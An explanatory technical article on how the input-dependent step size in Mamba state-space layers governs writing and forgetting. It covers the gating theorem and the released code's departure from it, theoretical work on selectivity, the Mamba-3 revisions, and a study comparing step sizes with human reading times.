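# How Mamba's input-dependent step size selects and forgets tokens

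## What the step size does in a Mamba layer

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for modeling text and other sequences. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A Mamba model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each layer carries a fixed-size memory, called the state, from one token to the next. At every token, the layer computes positive numbers called step sizes, written delta. A step size sets how strongly the token enters the state and how much of the older content fades.

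A Mamba layer has to select which tokens to keep because its state stays the same size however long the text is. A Transformer stores values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, and so does the work of predicting each new token. Mamba's state can be large. In an eight-billion-parameter model that Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied in *Beyond State Capacity*, the state of a single layer holds 1,048,576 numbers. But the state has to serve for the whole text, so Gu and Dao treat sequence modelling as a compression problem, in which a good model keeps the tokens that later predictions need and drops the rest.

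An update rule that treats every token alike is bad at remembering some tokens and ignoring others. Gu and Dao tested this with Selective Copying, a synthetic task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random positions among filler. The random spacing prevents the model from solving the task by counting positions, which would work if the spacing were regular. S4, an older model whose update uses the same coefficients at every token, reached 18.3% accuracy. A version whose coefficients depended on the token reached 97.0%. Those coefficients include B and C as well as delta, so the result supports token-dependent updating in general but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from delta.

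### One token through the block

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks of the same design. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) gives the computation for both the original block (Mamba-1) and its successor (Mamba-2). This section describes Mamba-1.

The block receives one vector for the current token. A matrix multiplication turns it into two vectors, x and z, each typically twice as wide as the input. Each coordinate of x is a channel. A short convolution mixes each channel's current value with its values at the previous few tokens, and the block then applies a smooth nonlinear function to the result. The layer uses the output to compute one delta for each channel and two lists of N numbers, B and C, that all the channels share. N was 16 in the standard model Gu and Dao used for their ablations.

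Every channel has its own small state of N numbers, and three equations govern it:

    delta_t = softplus(W x_t + b)
    h_t = exp(delta_t A) h_(t-1) + delta_t B_t x_t
    y_t = C_t h_t

Here h_(t-1) is the channel's state before token t, and h_t is its state afterwards. A is a list of N negative numbers, the decay rates, which are learned in training and are the same for every token. The retention factor, exp(delta_t A), lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the old state that remains. The channel's current value, x_t, is multiplied by the write weight, delta_t B_t, and added to the state. These multiplications are done entry by entry, so each of the N numbers in the state has its own retention factor. To read out the state, the layer weights the N entries by C_t and adds them up. In the first equation, x_t is instead the vector of all channels' values, because a channel's step size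 depends on the other channels' values as well as its own.

In the Mamba-1 code published by Hugging Face (2024), a company that distributes open models, the block then multiplies the channel's current value by a learned constant, D, and adds the product to y_t. This gives the token a path to the output that bypasses the state. Next, the output gate multiplies the sum by a function of z, the second vector from the start of the block. A last matrix multiplication restores the original width, and the model adds the result to the vector that entered the block.

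Because of these side paths, a token that adds nothing to the state can still affect the prediction at its own position, but it can't affect later positions through that state.

The output gate is easy to confuse with the step size, delta, because many authors call both of them gates. The output gate scales only what leaves the block at the current token and does not affect the state. In Gu and Dao's Selective Copying test, a Mamba block with its output gate but fixed coefficients in the state update reached 56.4% accuracy. This was much better than S4 alone, but the full Mamba block, whose coefficients depend on the token, reached 99.8%.

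Gu and Dao's formula for the write weight, the zero-order hold, assumes that the input stays constant for the length of the step. As *Mamba-3* (2026) explains, the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses the simpler product delta_t B_t instead. The two formulas nearly agree when delta is small but differ more as it grows, which matters for the proof that delta is a gate.

### The bias and the token-dependent part

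The softplus function, log(1 + exp(v)), turns any number v into a positive one. A very negative v gives a result near 0, and a large positive v comes out almost unchanged. In Mamba, the input to softplus is W x_t + b. Each channel has its own learned bias b, which is the same for every token and sets the channel's usual step size. The term W x_t changes with the token and moves the step size up or down from there.

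Gu and Dao initialize the biases to give, by themselves, step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. Hugging Face's code draws the starting step sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, so with this range about half the channels begin below 0.01. A channel that starts at exactly 0.01 has a bias of about -4.6. For a token to get a step size of 2 in that channel, the sum inside the softplus must rise to about 1.85, so W x_t has to contribute roughly +6.5.

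A channel may have a large average step size, delta, because its bias is high, even if it doesn't respond to any particular token. Such a channel has a short memory but isn't selecting anything. Evidence of selection has to come from how delta varies between tokens within a channel.

### Small steps and large steps

As delta approaches 0, the retention factor exp(delta A) approaches 1 and the write weight approaches 0, so the token leaves the state nearly unchanged. Gu and Dao give the filler word "um" as the kind of token a model could usefully skip this way. As delta grows, the retention factor approaches 0 and the write weight keeps increasing, so the current token replaces the old content.

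How much a layer forgets at a given step size delta depends on A, because only the product of the two enters the exponential. Gu and Dao initialize the decay rates in A at -1, -2, -3 and so on, down to -16 when the state has 16 entries. With these values, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the first entry and about 20% of the last. The same step size therefore produces both slow and fast forgetting within a channel, so the value of delta at a token doesn't determine the amount of forgetting on its own.

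Writing to the state depends on delta, B and x, which all vary with the token, so a small B can cancel the write that a large delta would otherwise make. Forgetting depends on delta and A, and A is the same for every token. Within a layer, the current token can therefore change how much of the old state remains only through delta. Gu and Dao considered making A depend on the token too, but left it fixed for simplicity. They expected similar performance either way, because A acts only through its product with delta.

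### What survives from one token to a later one

Dao and Gu expand the state update into a sum over all earlier tokens, and a formula for forgetting follows from it directly. Start with an empty state and write w_j for what token j adds, that is, delta_j B_j x_j. Then

    h_1 = w_1
    h_2 = exp(delta_2 A) w_1 + w_2
    h_3 = exp(delta_3 A) exp(delta_2 A) w_1 + exp(delta_3 A) w_2 + w_3

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by one more retention factor. A product of exponentials is the exponential of the sum, so the fraction of token j's contribution that survives to token i is

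    exp(A (delta_(j+1) + ... + delta_i))

The sum begins with the token after j. Token j's own step size determines how strongly the layer writes that token into its state, and the step sizes of later tokens determine how long it stays there.

Suppose a state has one entry, with A = -1, and three tokens have step sizes 0.01, 0.01 and 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let B and x equal 1 for every token.

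| Token | Step size | Fraction of old state kept | Amount written | State afterwards | Fraction of this write left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.135 | 2 | 2.0027 | 100% |

About 13% of the first token's write survives, since exp(-(0.01 + 2)) is 0.134. The third token causes nearly all of the loss. The first token was also written weakly, so what remains of it makes up less than 0.1% of the final state. If the large step comes first instead, with step sizes 2, 0.01 and 0.01, 98% of the first token's write survives and that token dominates the final state.

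The decay rate matters here as much as the step sizes. In the original order, 82% of the first token's write would remain with A = -0.1, and practically none with A = -16.

Mamba's equations come from a continuous-time system, and *MambaByte* (Wang, Gangavarapu et al., 2024), a version of Mamba that reads raw bytes, interprets delta as the time that passes between one token and the next. The step sizes then add up to the elapsed time, and the contents of the state decay over that time at the rate A. Two hundred tokens with steps of 0.01 erase exactly as much as one token with a step of 2. A long run of unimportant tokens can therefore erase the information stored from an earlier one even though each of them erases very little, which is the source of the limits at long context.

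### One step size per channel or per head

In Mamba-1 each channel has its own delta, but all the deltas in a layer come from the same few numbers. The layer compresses the token's vector to these numbers, then expands them into one value per channel. Gu and Dao first compressed the vector to a single number, reasoning that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it. They then found that keeping more numbers improved predictions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 8.97 with one number to 8.71 with 64.

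Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and all the channels in a head share one step size and one decay rate. In Mamba-1, each channel has N decay rates, one for each entry in its state. Changing one step size is therefore a much coarser intervention in Mamba-2. In the eight-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from Yarden and colleagues' study, a layer has 8,192 channels in 128 heads, and each channel has a state of 128 numbers, so changing one step size changes the retention of 8,192 state entries by the same factor. In a Mamba-1 layer with 16 entries per channel, it changes the retention of 16 entries, each by a different factor.

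Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also compute delta from different inputs. Mamba-1 computes it after the short convolution, so the preceding few tokens can affect it directly. Dao and Gu moved the computation to the start of the Mamba-2 block, mainly so that several processors could share the work more efficiently. In the Mamba-2 code from Hugging Face (2024), the convolution therefore acts on x, B and C but not on delta. Neither version uses the layer's own state to compute delta, so if a token's importance depends on something much earlier in the text, lower layers have to bring that information into the token's vector before it can affect the step size.

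### Probing, ablation and patching

Researchers have studied step sizes mainly with three methods, and the methods support different kinds of conclusion.

Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's internal values, such as the step sizes of one layer, to test whether particular information can be read from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so Yarden and colleagues treat their own probe results as correlational.

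Ablation means removing a component, or flattening it to a constant, and measuring what the model then does worse. Gu and Dao ablated by training separate models of about 350 million parameters, each with a different choice of token-dependent coefficients:

| Coefficients that depend on the token | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B only | 10.15 |
| C only | 9.98 |
| Delta only | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
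| Delta, B and C | 8.71 |

Making delta alone depend on the token helps more than doing the same for B or C alone, and Gu and Dao call delta the most important of the three. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Making delta depend on the token lowers this loss by about 0.11 nats when B and C are fixed, but by about 0.05 when they already vary, so B and C can evidently do part of what delta does.

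Each of these models was trained without the missing part, so the comparison measures what training can achieve in its absence. Ablating a finished model instead tests what that model has come to depend on, and the damage may come partly from values that never occurred in training. Deleting a channel removes its input, state and output along with its step size, so the harm cannot be attributed to delta. Holding the channel's delta at its average and changing nothing else is a much narrower test.

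Patching means running the model on one input while replacing an internal value with the value it had on another input. If the output changes accordingly, the value has a causal effect on it, at least for those inputs. Yarden and colleagues patch in both directions. Inserting step sizes from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient for success, and the reverse swap tests whether they are necessary. Patching cannot explain how the step sizes came to differ. Patching delta also cannot separate writing from forgetting, because it changes both the retention factor and the write weight. Separating them would require replacing exp(delta A) and delta B one at a time.

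## The proof that the step size is a gate, and where it stops holding

Delta changes forgetting and writing together because Gu and Dao chose its formula to match a gate in older recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward, as Mamba does. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state the new input replaces. Gu and Dao proved in a few lines that a simplified Mamba layer is a gated recurrent network. Most of the proof's assumptions do not hold in working Mamba models.

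### Gates as a response to uneven time

Engineers first added gates to recurrent networks because the networks then learned better, without much theory behind the choice. An ordinary recurrent network copes badly with a change of pace. Inserting a fixed number of blanks between the items of a sequence can make a task impossible for it to learn. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) derived gates from the requirement that a network be able to handle data arriving at any pace, including one that changes along the way.

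They started from a continuous-time version of the ordinary network:

    dh/dt = f(x, h) - h

Here f is the network's usual function of its input and state, and the second term makes the state fade. If the data run at speed g(t), everything in the equation happens g(t) times as fast:

    dh/dt = g(t) f(x, h) - g(t) h

The network can't know the speed in advance, so it has to learn g as a function of the data. With one unit of time per item, the equation becomes

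    h_(t+1) = g_t f(x_t, h_t) + (1 - g_t) h_t

This is a gated network. The same g_t controls writing and erasing because both speed up when time runs faster, and information lasts for roughly 1/g_t steps. Tallec and Ollivier note that moving from continuous time back to separate items is an approximation that holds only while g_t is not much larger than 1. A gate between 0 and 1 meets this condition, and the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), is the usual way to produce one.

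A constant gate is enough when a sequence is slowed by a fixed factor. The gate needs to respond to the data only when the pace varies. Tallec and Ollivier trained small networks to output the previous character of a random sequence, and made the task harder by repeating every character a fixed number of times. Networks with a learned constant in place of the gate reached zero loss, as gated networks did.

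Mamba's step size has both of these parts, since the bias sets a channel's usual pace and the other term varies with the token. The starting values are also similar. For a memory of about T steps, Tallec and Ollivier recommend starting the gate's bias at -log(T - 1). With T = 100 this is -4.6, the same bias that gives a Mamba channel a step size of 0.01.

Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*, reached the gate from the opposite direction. Their layer, a forerunner of Mamba, starts from a continuous-time system and uses a step size to turn it into token-by-token updates. In the simplest such system, the state drifts towards the current input:

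    dh/dt = -h + x

Backward Euler, a standard numerical method, takes the rate of change at the end of the step:

    h_t = h_(t-1) + delta (-h_t + x_t)

Solving for h_t puts a weight of 1/(1 + delta) on the old state and delta/(1 + delta) on the input. If delta = exp(z), these weights are exactly 1 - sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(z). An ordinary gate is therefore equivalent to a variable step size. Gu and colleagues' layer, however, used the same step size at every token, so the step size could set how long the layer remembered but couldn't select among tokens.

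### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 in Gu and Dao's paper extends this result to Mamba. It concerns a channel whose state is a single number, with A = -1 and B = 1, so the system is again dh/dt = -h + x. Delta is softplus(z), where z is a weighted sum of the token's features plus the bias. The proof computes the retention factor, then the write weight.

For the retention factor, substitute the definition of softplus:

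    exp(delta A) = exp(-delta)
                 = exp(-log(1 + exp(z)))
                 = 1 / (1 + exp(z))
                 = 1 - sigmoid(z)

The step size uses softplus because its logarithm cancels the exponential in the retention factor and leaves a sigmoid. Setting delta = exp(z), which gives a sigmoid with backward Euler, would give exp(-exp(z)) here.

For the write weight, the theorem uses the zero-order hold, whose exact formula is (exp(delta A) - 1) B / A. With A = -1 and B = 1 this becomes

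    (exp(-delta) - 1) / (-1) = 1 - exp(-delta)
                             = sigmoid(z)

Writing g_t for sigmoid(z) gives the gated update:

    h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

The two weights add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the current value. The write weight stays below 1 however large delta becomes.

Even under these assumptions, Mamba matches only a simple kind of gated network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the classic gated design, has separate gates for writing and forgetting, and it computes both partly from what it carried over from the previous step. Mamba uses one gate for both and computes it without using the layer's state.

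### The released code writes more than the theorem allows

The code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses delta times B as the write weight instead of the exact formula. With A = -1 and B = 1, the two rules compare as follows:

| z | Step size | Retention factor | Write weight in the theorem | Write weight in the code | Sum of the code's two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.000 |
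| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.127 | 2.246 |

The retention factor is the same under both rules, so delta remains an exact forget gate when A = -1. The code's write weight is close to the theorem's only for small steps. At z = 2 it is 2.4 times the theorem's value, and it has no upper limit.

*Mamba-3 Part 2*, a post on Tri Dao's website, says that the code "frankensteined" two numerical methods, taking the retention factor from the zero-order hold and the write weight from Euler's method. Lahoti and colleagues explain in *Mamba-3* that the code's version of Euler's method uses only the value at the end of the step, so none of the new input fades. Input that arrives early in the step should have faded a little by then.

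The error depends on how much fading the method leaves out, so it depends on A as well as delta. At a step size of 0.1, the top of the range Gu and Dao use to initialize the biases, the code writes about 5% more than the exact formula when A = -1 and twice as much when A = -16.

At large steps, delta therefore stops behaving like a gate and mostly scales how strongly the layer writes the new token. With A = -1, steps of 5 and 10 both erase more than 99% of the old state, but the code writes the token twice as strongly at 10 as at 5. The layer can offset this by making B smaller, so the mismatch need not hurt the model. However, a researcher can't read a step size of 10 as a gate that is slightly more open than at 5.

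### One step size, several rates of forgetting

In the theorem the state is a single number, whereas a standard Mamba-1 channel has 16, each with its own decay rate. For decay rates other than -1, the retention factor is the theorem's value raised to a power:

    exp(delta A) = (1 - sigmoid(z))^|A|

At z = -4, where delta is 0.018, the entry with A = -1 keeps 98% of its content and the entry with A = -16 keeps 75%. If every token had this step size, the first entry would lose half its content in about 38 tokens and the second in about 2.4.

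The decay rate also affects which tokens clear the state. The entry with A = -1 loses half its content in one token at z = 0, while the entry with A = -16 loses half at z = -3.1. Between these two values, a token leaves most of the slow entry in place and erases most of the fast one, so the step can be called "keeping" or "forgetting" only with respect to a particular entry.

These figures use the initial decay rates, which training then adjusts. Starting with a spread of rates seems to help a little. In Gu and Dao's language models of about 350 million parameters, starting every entry at -1/2 gave a perplexity of 8.85, compared with 8.71 for the usual spread from -1 to -16. Random starting rates also gave 8.71, so the exact pattern doesn't seem to matter.

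Mamba-2 is closer to the theorem in this respect, because each step erases the same fraction of every entry in a head. A Mamba-2 model can still forget at several speeds, but only by using different heads.

### Writing without erasing

The step size alone can't write a token strongly without also erasing much of the old state. In the code, with A = -1 and B = 1, a write weight of 1 requires a step size of 1, which keeps only 37% of the old state. This works poorly for a memory that has to collect several facts, because each new fact weakens the earlier ones.

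B loosens the connection between forgetting and writing. A step size of 0.01 with B = 100 also gives a write weight of 1, but keeps 99% of the old state. A large step with B near 0 erases the old state without writing the new token. Since B has a separate value for each entry of the state, the layer can also write different tokens to different parts of it, and C sets which parts the layer reads. In the theorem, B is fixed at 1, so delta alone sets both how much the layer forgets and how much it writes.

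Gu and Dao's experiments from 2023 show how much the fuller design matters. They attribute delta's lead over B and C in their ablation to its connection with gating. But they also varied the size of each channel's state, in models where delta always depended on the token:

| Numbers in each channel's state | Perplexity with B and C fixed | Perplexity with B and C depending on the token |
|---|---|---|
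| 1 | 9.88 | 9.73 |
| 4 | 9.82 | 9.09 |
| 16 | 9.81 | 8.71 |

When the state holds one number per channel, as in the theorem, letting B and C vary with the token lowers perplexity by only 0.15. With 16 numbers per channel, it lowers perplexity by 1.10. If B and C don't depend on the token, the 15 additional numbers and their different decay rates lower perplexity by just 0.07. The theorem therefore describes a setting in which delta does nearly all the selecting, but the models people use get much of their advantage from a larger state, which helps little unless B and C also vary.

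Gu and Dao's Selective Copying test, in which a model must reproduce 16 variably spaced tokens from a sequence of 4,096, shows why a gate has to act on the state. H3, an older block that multiplies a layer's inputs and outputs by token-dependent factors, reached 57.0% accuracy with the fixed S4 update inside it and 99.7% with Mamba's token-dependent update. Scaling the inputs or outputs of a layer with fixed dynamics doesn't change how long its state lasts, so it can't make up for the variable spacing. The token-dependent update can, but here too the swap changed B and C along with delta, so the gain can't be attributed to delta alone.

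### How far small steps can slow forgetting

In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) asked what a variable delta adds to a layer's long-term memory. They measured memory by sensitivity, which is how much the current state would change if an earlier input changed slightly. If the sensitivity is zero, the state holds no information about that input.

Huang and colleagues proved that sensitivity decays exponentially in Mamba, as it does in S4D, a simplified S4 with the same coefficients at every token. In S4D the exponent grows with the number of tokens that have passed, whereas in Mamba it grows with the sum of their step sizes, as in the survival formula. Mamba can therefore slow the decay by taking small steps, which they call "freezing time".

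Small steps do not preserve sensitivity indefinitely if they stay the same size. Huang and colleagues' second lemma guarantees lasting sensitivity only if the sum of all the step sizes, multiplied by the size of A, stays below a constant c however long the text becomes. At least a fraction exp(-c) of the original sensitivity then survives. To keep 37% of it over 10,000 tokens with A = -1, the average step would have to be 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest step size that Gu and Dao's starting biases produce.

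The condition also limits how much the layer can write, because in the released code the same small steps multiply what it writes. If the step sizes have a bounded sum and the values of B and x stay within some range, the total amount the channel ever writes is bounded too. A channel therefore can't keep its old content forever and also keep recording new tokens at full strength. Huang and colleagues' lower bound reflects this by including the step size of the remembered token, since a token that came in with a tiny step left little to preserve.

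#### Keeping one token by its position

Huang and colleagues also proved that a variable delta can make the weight of past inputs jump, so that everything before a certain token has almost no weight and everything after it has a constant weight. With a fixed step, the weight can only fall off smoothly with distance. Three such jumps combine into a Haar wavelet, a block of positive weights followed by a block of negative ones. As a result, the error in approximating a function with sudden jumps can shrink exponentially as the state size N grows, while their bound for S4D shrinks only in proportion to 1/N.

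Only delta depends on the input in this argument, so the result is about delta itself. But the argument uses a formula in which delta affects forgetting and does not scale what is written to the state. In the released code, the near-zero steps that preserve the state would also write almost nothing to it, so a real layer would need a large B to compensate.

Huang and colleagues trained tiny models, without the short convolution or the output gate, on a task called Keep n-th, in which the model must report the token at a given position in a random sequence, here the fifth of 50. Mamba scored 8%. When they added the position to each token's vector, Mamba scored 100%, while S4D stayed at 8%. Delta in these models depends only on the current token, so without position information it can't treat the fifth token differently from the same token elsewhere. A full Mamba model has the short convolution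 and lower layers, which might supply that information.

In the Mamba models that solved the task, the retention factors were mostly near 0 before the token to keep and near 1 from that token on, as one would expect if delta does the selecting. But B and C were also free to vary, and the measurement doesn't test what would happen if delta alone were held constant.

#### Remembering pairs and replacing old ones

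Delta doesn't have to single out any token in associative recall, a task where the model sees a list of keys and values, then some of the keys again, and must give the matching values. Huang and colleagues constructed a one-layer Mamba that solves this task exactly without an output gate. B sends each value to a part of the state reserved for its key, and C reads that part when the key returns.

They also found an exact solution with S4D in place of Mamba's update, provided the block keeps its convolution and output gate, but this solution needs wider vectors. Success at this kind of recall is therefore poor evidence that a model uses delta as a gate. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) later proved tighter bounds on the model size the task requires and extended the analysis to Mamba models with several layers.

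Delta becomes useful when a key can appear again with a new value. In the induction heads task, the model must report which token followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, so it has to erase a key's outdated value while leaving the other keys alone. Huang and colleagues' constructions give each key its own entry, at the same place in every channel's state. A Mamba-1 layer has a separate delta for each channel, but that delta acts on all the channel's entries at once, so it can't clear one key without disturbing the rest.

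Huang and colleagues therefore tried a variant with a separate delta for each entry, shared across the channels. They proved that one layer of it can solve the task, and in training it matched or beat standard Mamba at every size they tested. But the variant's update equation also leaves delta out of the write weight, so the improvement might come partly from writing without erasing.

### Mamba-3's update rule

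Lahoti and colleagues revised the write rule itself in Mamba-3. The old code counts only the input at the end of a step. Mamba-3 combines the inputs at both ends, with the earlier one faded by the retention factor:

    h_t = r_t h_(t-1) + delta_t [(1 - lambda_t) r_t u_(t-1) + lambda_t u_t]

Here r_t is the retention factor, and u_t is the product of B_t and x_t, the token's input before delta scales it. The layer computes lambda_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Setting lambda_t to 1 gives the rule in the Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 code, while setting it to 1/2 gives the trapezoidal rule, a standard and more accurate approximation of the same integral.

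The new rule can bring the weights closer to those of a true gate, which add up to 1. With A = -1, B = 1 and lambda = 1/2, the three weights add up to 1.02 at a step size of 0.693 and to 1.31 at 2.127, compared with 1.19 and 2.25 for the old code. But Mamba-3 doesn't hold lambda near 1/2, because Lahoti and colleagues found the model performed better without that constraint. The added flexibility evidently helped more than numerical accuracy would have.

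Lambda also weakens the link between writing and erasing. When delta is large and lambda is near 0, the layer clears the old state but writes very little of the current token. That token can still enter at the next step, with a strength that depends on the next token's delta and lambda. In Mamba-3, a token's own step size alone therefore no longer determines how strongly the layer writes it.

In models with 440 million parameters, the new rule by itself lowered perplexity only slightly, from 16.68 to 16.49. Adding learned constants to B and C lowered it further, to 15.72.

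A second change removes the link between writing and erasing, at least in principle. Mamba-3 makes the decay rate A depend on the token, so the layer can combine a large delta with an A near 0 to write strongly while forgetting almost nothing. But *Mamba-3* reports similar performance with and without this change, much as Gu and Dao had expected in 2023. The link may therefore do little harm to earlier models in practice, perhaps because B already lets them adjust how strongly they write without changing how much they erase.

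Mamba-3 also uses the step size to rotate the state, which a gate in the theorem's sense cannot do. A retention factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored number but can't change its sign. This makes it hard to track parity (whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s), because each new 1 has to flip the answer. Mamba-3 treats the state as pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at every token by an angle proportional to the step size. It scored 100% on the parity task, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotation did no better than guessing.

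## Step sizes on ordinary English text and human reading times

In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) recorded delta for each word of two English collections, using Mamba-1 models with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters. These recordings show which words get large steps when a trained model processes ordinary prose, which the theorem and the synthetic tasks don't show. They also compared delta with the time people spent reading the same words. If delta is the time that passes at a token, a word with a larger step should take the model longer to process, and people may also need longer to read it. The model's "time" is notional, because a Mamba layer does the same amount of arithmetic for every token.

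### The texts, the readers and the regression

One collection, Natural Stories, has ten stories of about 1,000 words each. For *The Natural Stories Corpus*, Futrell, Gibson and colleagues (2017) edited existing texts to include many constructions that are rare in everyday prose, while keeping them fluent. The syntax is therefore harder than in most English text. Online, 181 native speakers read the stories by pressing a key to reveal each word and hide the previous one. Most people read five stories, and the researchers dropped a reading if the person got fewer than five of six comprehension questions right, which left roughly 90 readings of each story.

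The other collection, *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), contains the eye movements of 360 native speakers reading Guardian articles one paragraph at a time. Half saw a question before each paragraph and looked for the answer. Yamamoto and colleagues used the other 180, who read in the ordinary way. They tried to predict first-pass time, which is how long the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it, and regression-path duration, which also counts any time spent looking back before the reader moves on.

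Yamamoto and colleagues averaged delta over the channels of each layer to get one number per token in each layer. If a word consisted of several tokens, they used the largest of the tokens' averages. Interpreting delta literally as time would mean adding the averages instead.

An earlier Japanese version of the study, from March 2026, describes the regression for Natural Stories. Yamamoto and colleagues took the logarithm of each reading time, removed differences in overall speed between readers, and averaged what remained across readers. They predicted this value from delta at the current word and at the two words before it, because a difficult word often slows people down on the next ones. They split the words into ten equal parts, measured the error on each part after fitting the regression to the other nine, and repeated this 50 times. They used a permutation test to check whether delta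 reduced the error by more than chance would.

The control variables were the word's length, its frequency, its position in the story and in the sentence, and its surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the word, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Yamamoto and colleagues used surprisal from GPT-2, an older Transformer model, and also ran the comparison with surprisal from Mamba.

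### Where the steps are large

In nearly every layer of the 130-million-parameter model, delta is larger at the first word of a sentence and falls as the sentence goes on. Yamamoto and colleagues left out the first and last words of sentences when they calculated the second correlation, so the larger values at the first word can't explain that correlation.

Delta also rises where large syntactic units begin or end. Yamamoto and colleagues found that larger steps go with greater syntactic distance between neighboring words, which is the length of the path between them in the sentence's parse tree. In "the dog slept", the path from "dog" to "slept" is longer than the path from "the" to "dog" because it has to leave the noun phrase and enter the verb phrase, while "the" and "dog" belong to the same noun phrase.

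These patterns are evidence of selection, since the channels' biases alone can't produce them. Most layers apparently replace more of their state when a sentence or a large phrase begins and keep more of it in between.

However, a layer could produce much of this pattern without representing grammar. The short convolution lets the step size depend directly on the previous few tokens, so the layer could detect a new sentence from a full stop followed by a capital letter. Words such as "that" and "which" often open a clause, and the layer could learn to take larger steps at those particular words. Yamamoto and colleagues do not explain how the model learned to take larger steps at these places.

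The step sizes of layers 16 and 17 of the small model, counting from 0, respond less to sentence starts, position in the sentence and syntactic distance than those of other layers, but they get smaller as the story proceeds. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these layers keep information about the story as a whole. A layer that clears its state at every sentence couldn't do this, but avoiding these resets isn't enough to keep the information, since many moderate steps erase as much as a single large one.

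### How well delta predicts reading times

R-squared is the share of the variation between words that a regression accounts for. On Natural Stories, the best single layer reached 0.22 in the larger model and 0.18 in the smaller one, where it was layer 17. According to the March version, GPT-2 surprisal alone gives 0.21, word length 0.19, frequency 0.22 and position 0.23. A single layer's delta is therefore about as good a predictor as the standard ones, though choosing the best of 24 or 64 layers favors delta in this comparison.

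| Model | Reading measure | R-squared of best layer alone | Layers that predict alone | Layers that still predict with controls | R-squared of controls plus best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | Natural Stories, self-paced | 0.18 | 20 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 0.54 |
| 130M | OneStop, first pass | 0.04 | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 0.21 |
| 130M | OneStop, regression path | 0.01 | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 0.10 |
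| 2.8B | Natural Stories, self-paced | 0.22 | 64 of 64 | 26 of 64 | 0.54 |
| 2.8B | OneStop, first pass | 0.03 | 64 of 64 | 61 of 64 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | OneStop, regression path | 0.01 | 46 of 64 | 42 of 64 | 0.10 |

The controls in the table include GPT-2 surprisal, and delta from some layers still improves the prediction of reading times, so delta isn't simply another measure of how unexpected a word is. But the improvement is small. In the March version, the controls gave an R-squared of 0.52 on Natural Stories, and adding delta from layer 17 raised it to 0.53.

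The number of layers that pass the test is a poor guide to the strength of the relationship. More layers survive the controls on OneStop, where delta explains almost nothing, than on Natural Stories. The number also depends on the analysis. For the small model on Natural Stories, it was 14 in the March version and is 8 in the later version.

Position may account for a good part of layer 17's success. Reading times in self-paced experiments usually fall as people read on, and the step sizes in layers 16 and 17 also shrink over the story. Two quantities that drift in the same direction will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The regression controls for position, but if readers speed up quickly at first and then level off, a linear control would miss some of the drift.

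The regression coefficients also complicate the idea of delta as processing time. Without controls, larger steps in layer 17 go with slower reading, as the idea predicts. With controls, the coefficient for the current word drops from 16.90 to -0.80, and the positive relationship remains only for the two preceding words. In layers 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10, larger steps go with slightly faster reading even without controls. These layers pass the test because it measures only whether delta improves the prediction, regardless of whether larger steps go with slower or faster reading.

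#### The weaker fit on eye-tracking data

Noise explains some of the difference between the two collections. In OneStop, 30 ordinary readers saw each version of a paragraph, about a third as many as read each story in Natural Stories. Averages over fewer people are less reliable, which lowers the fit of every predictor, including the controls. But delta also does worse on OneStop relative to the controls. In the small model, delta from the best layer alone reaches a third of the full regression's R-squared on Natural Stories and about a fifth on OneStop's first-pass times.

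Layers 16 and 17 also lose their lead on OneStop. Yamamoto and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because people reading one word at a time have to rely on memory for the earlier text, whereas people whose eyes can move freely can look back. Text length may also matter. OneStop's paragraphs average 120 words in the original version and 97 in the simplified one, which leaves less room for the gradual drift these layers show over a 1,000-word story.

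### Removing one layer's state at a time

Yamamoto and colleagues used passkey retrieval to test whether layers 16 and 17 carry information over long distances. Each input began with a sentence giving a six-digit number, continued with repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green", and ended by asking for the number. The inputs were about 600 to 1,000 tokens long, with 1,000 examples at each length. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the number exactly.

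Yamamoto and colleagues then set the write weight to zero at every token in one layer only. Nothing enters that layer's state, so it stays at zero. The current token can still pass through the layer by the paths that bypass the state.

Accuracy fell sharply when they did this to layer 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17. The model never gave the right number without the state of layer 0 or layer 17, even at 600 tokens. Without layer 16's state, it was right in somewhat over 10% of cases at 800 tokens.

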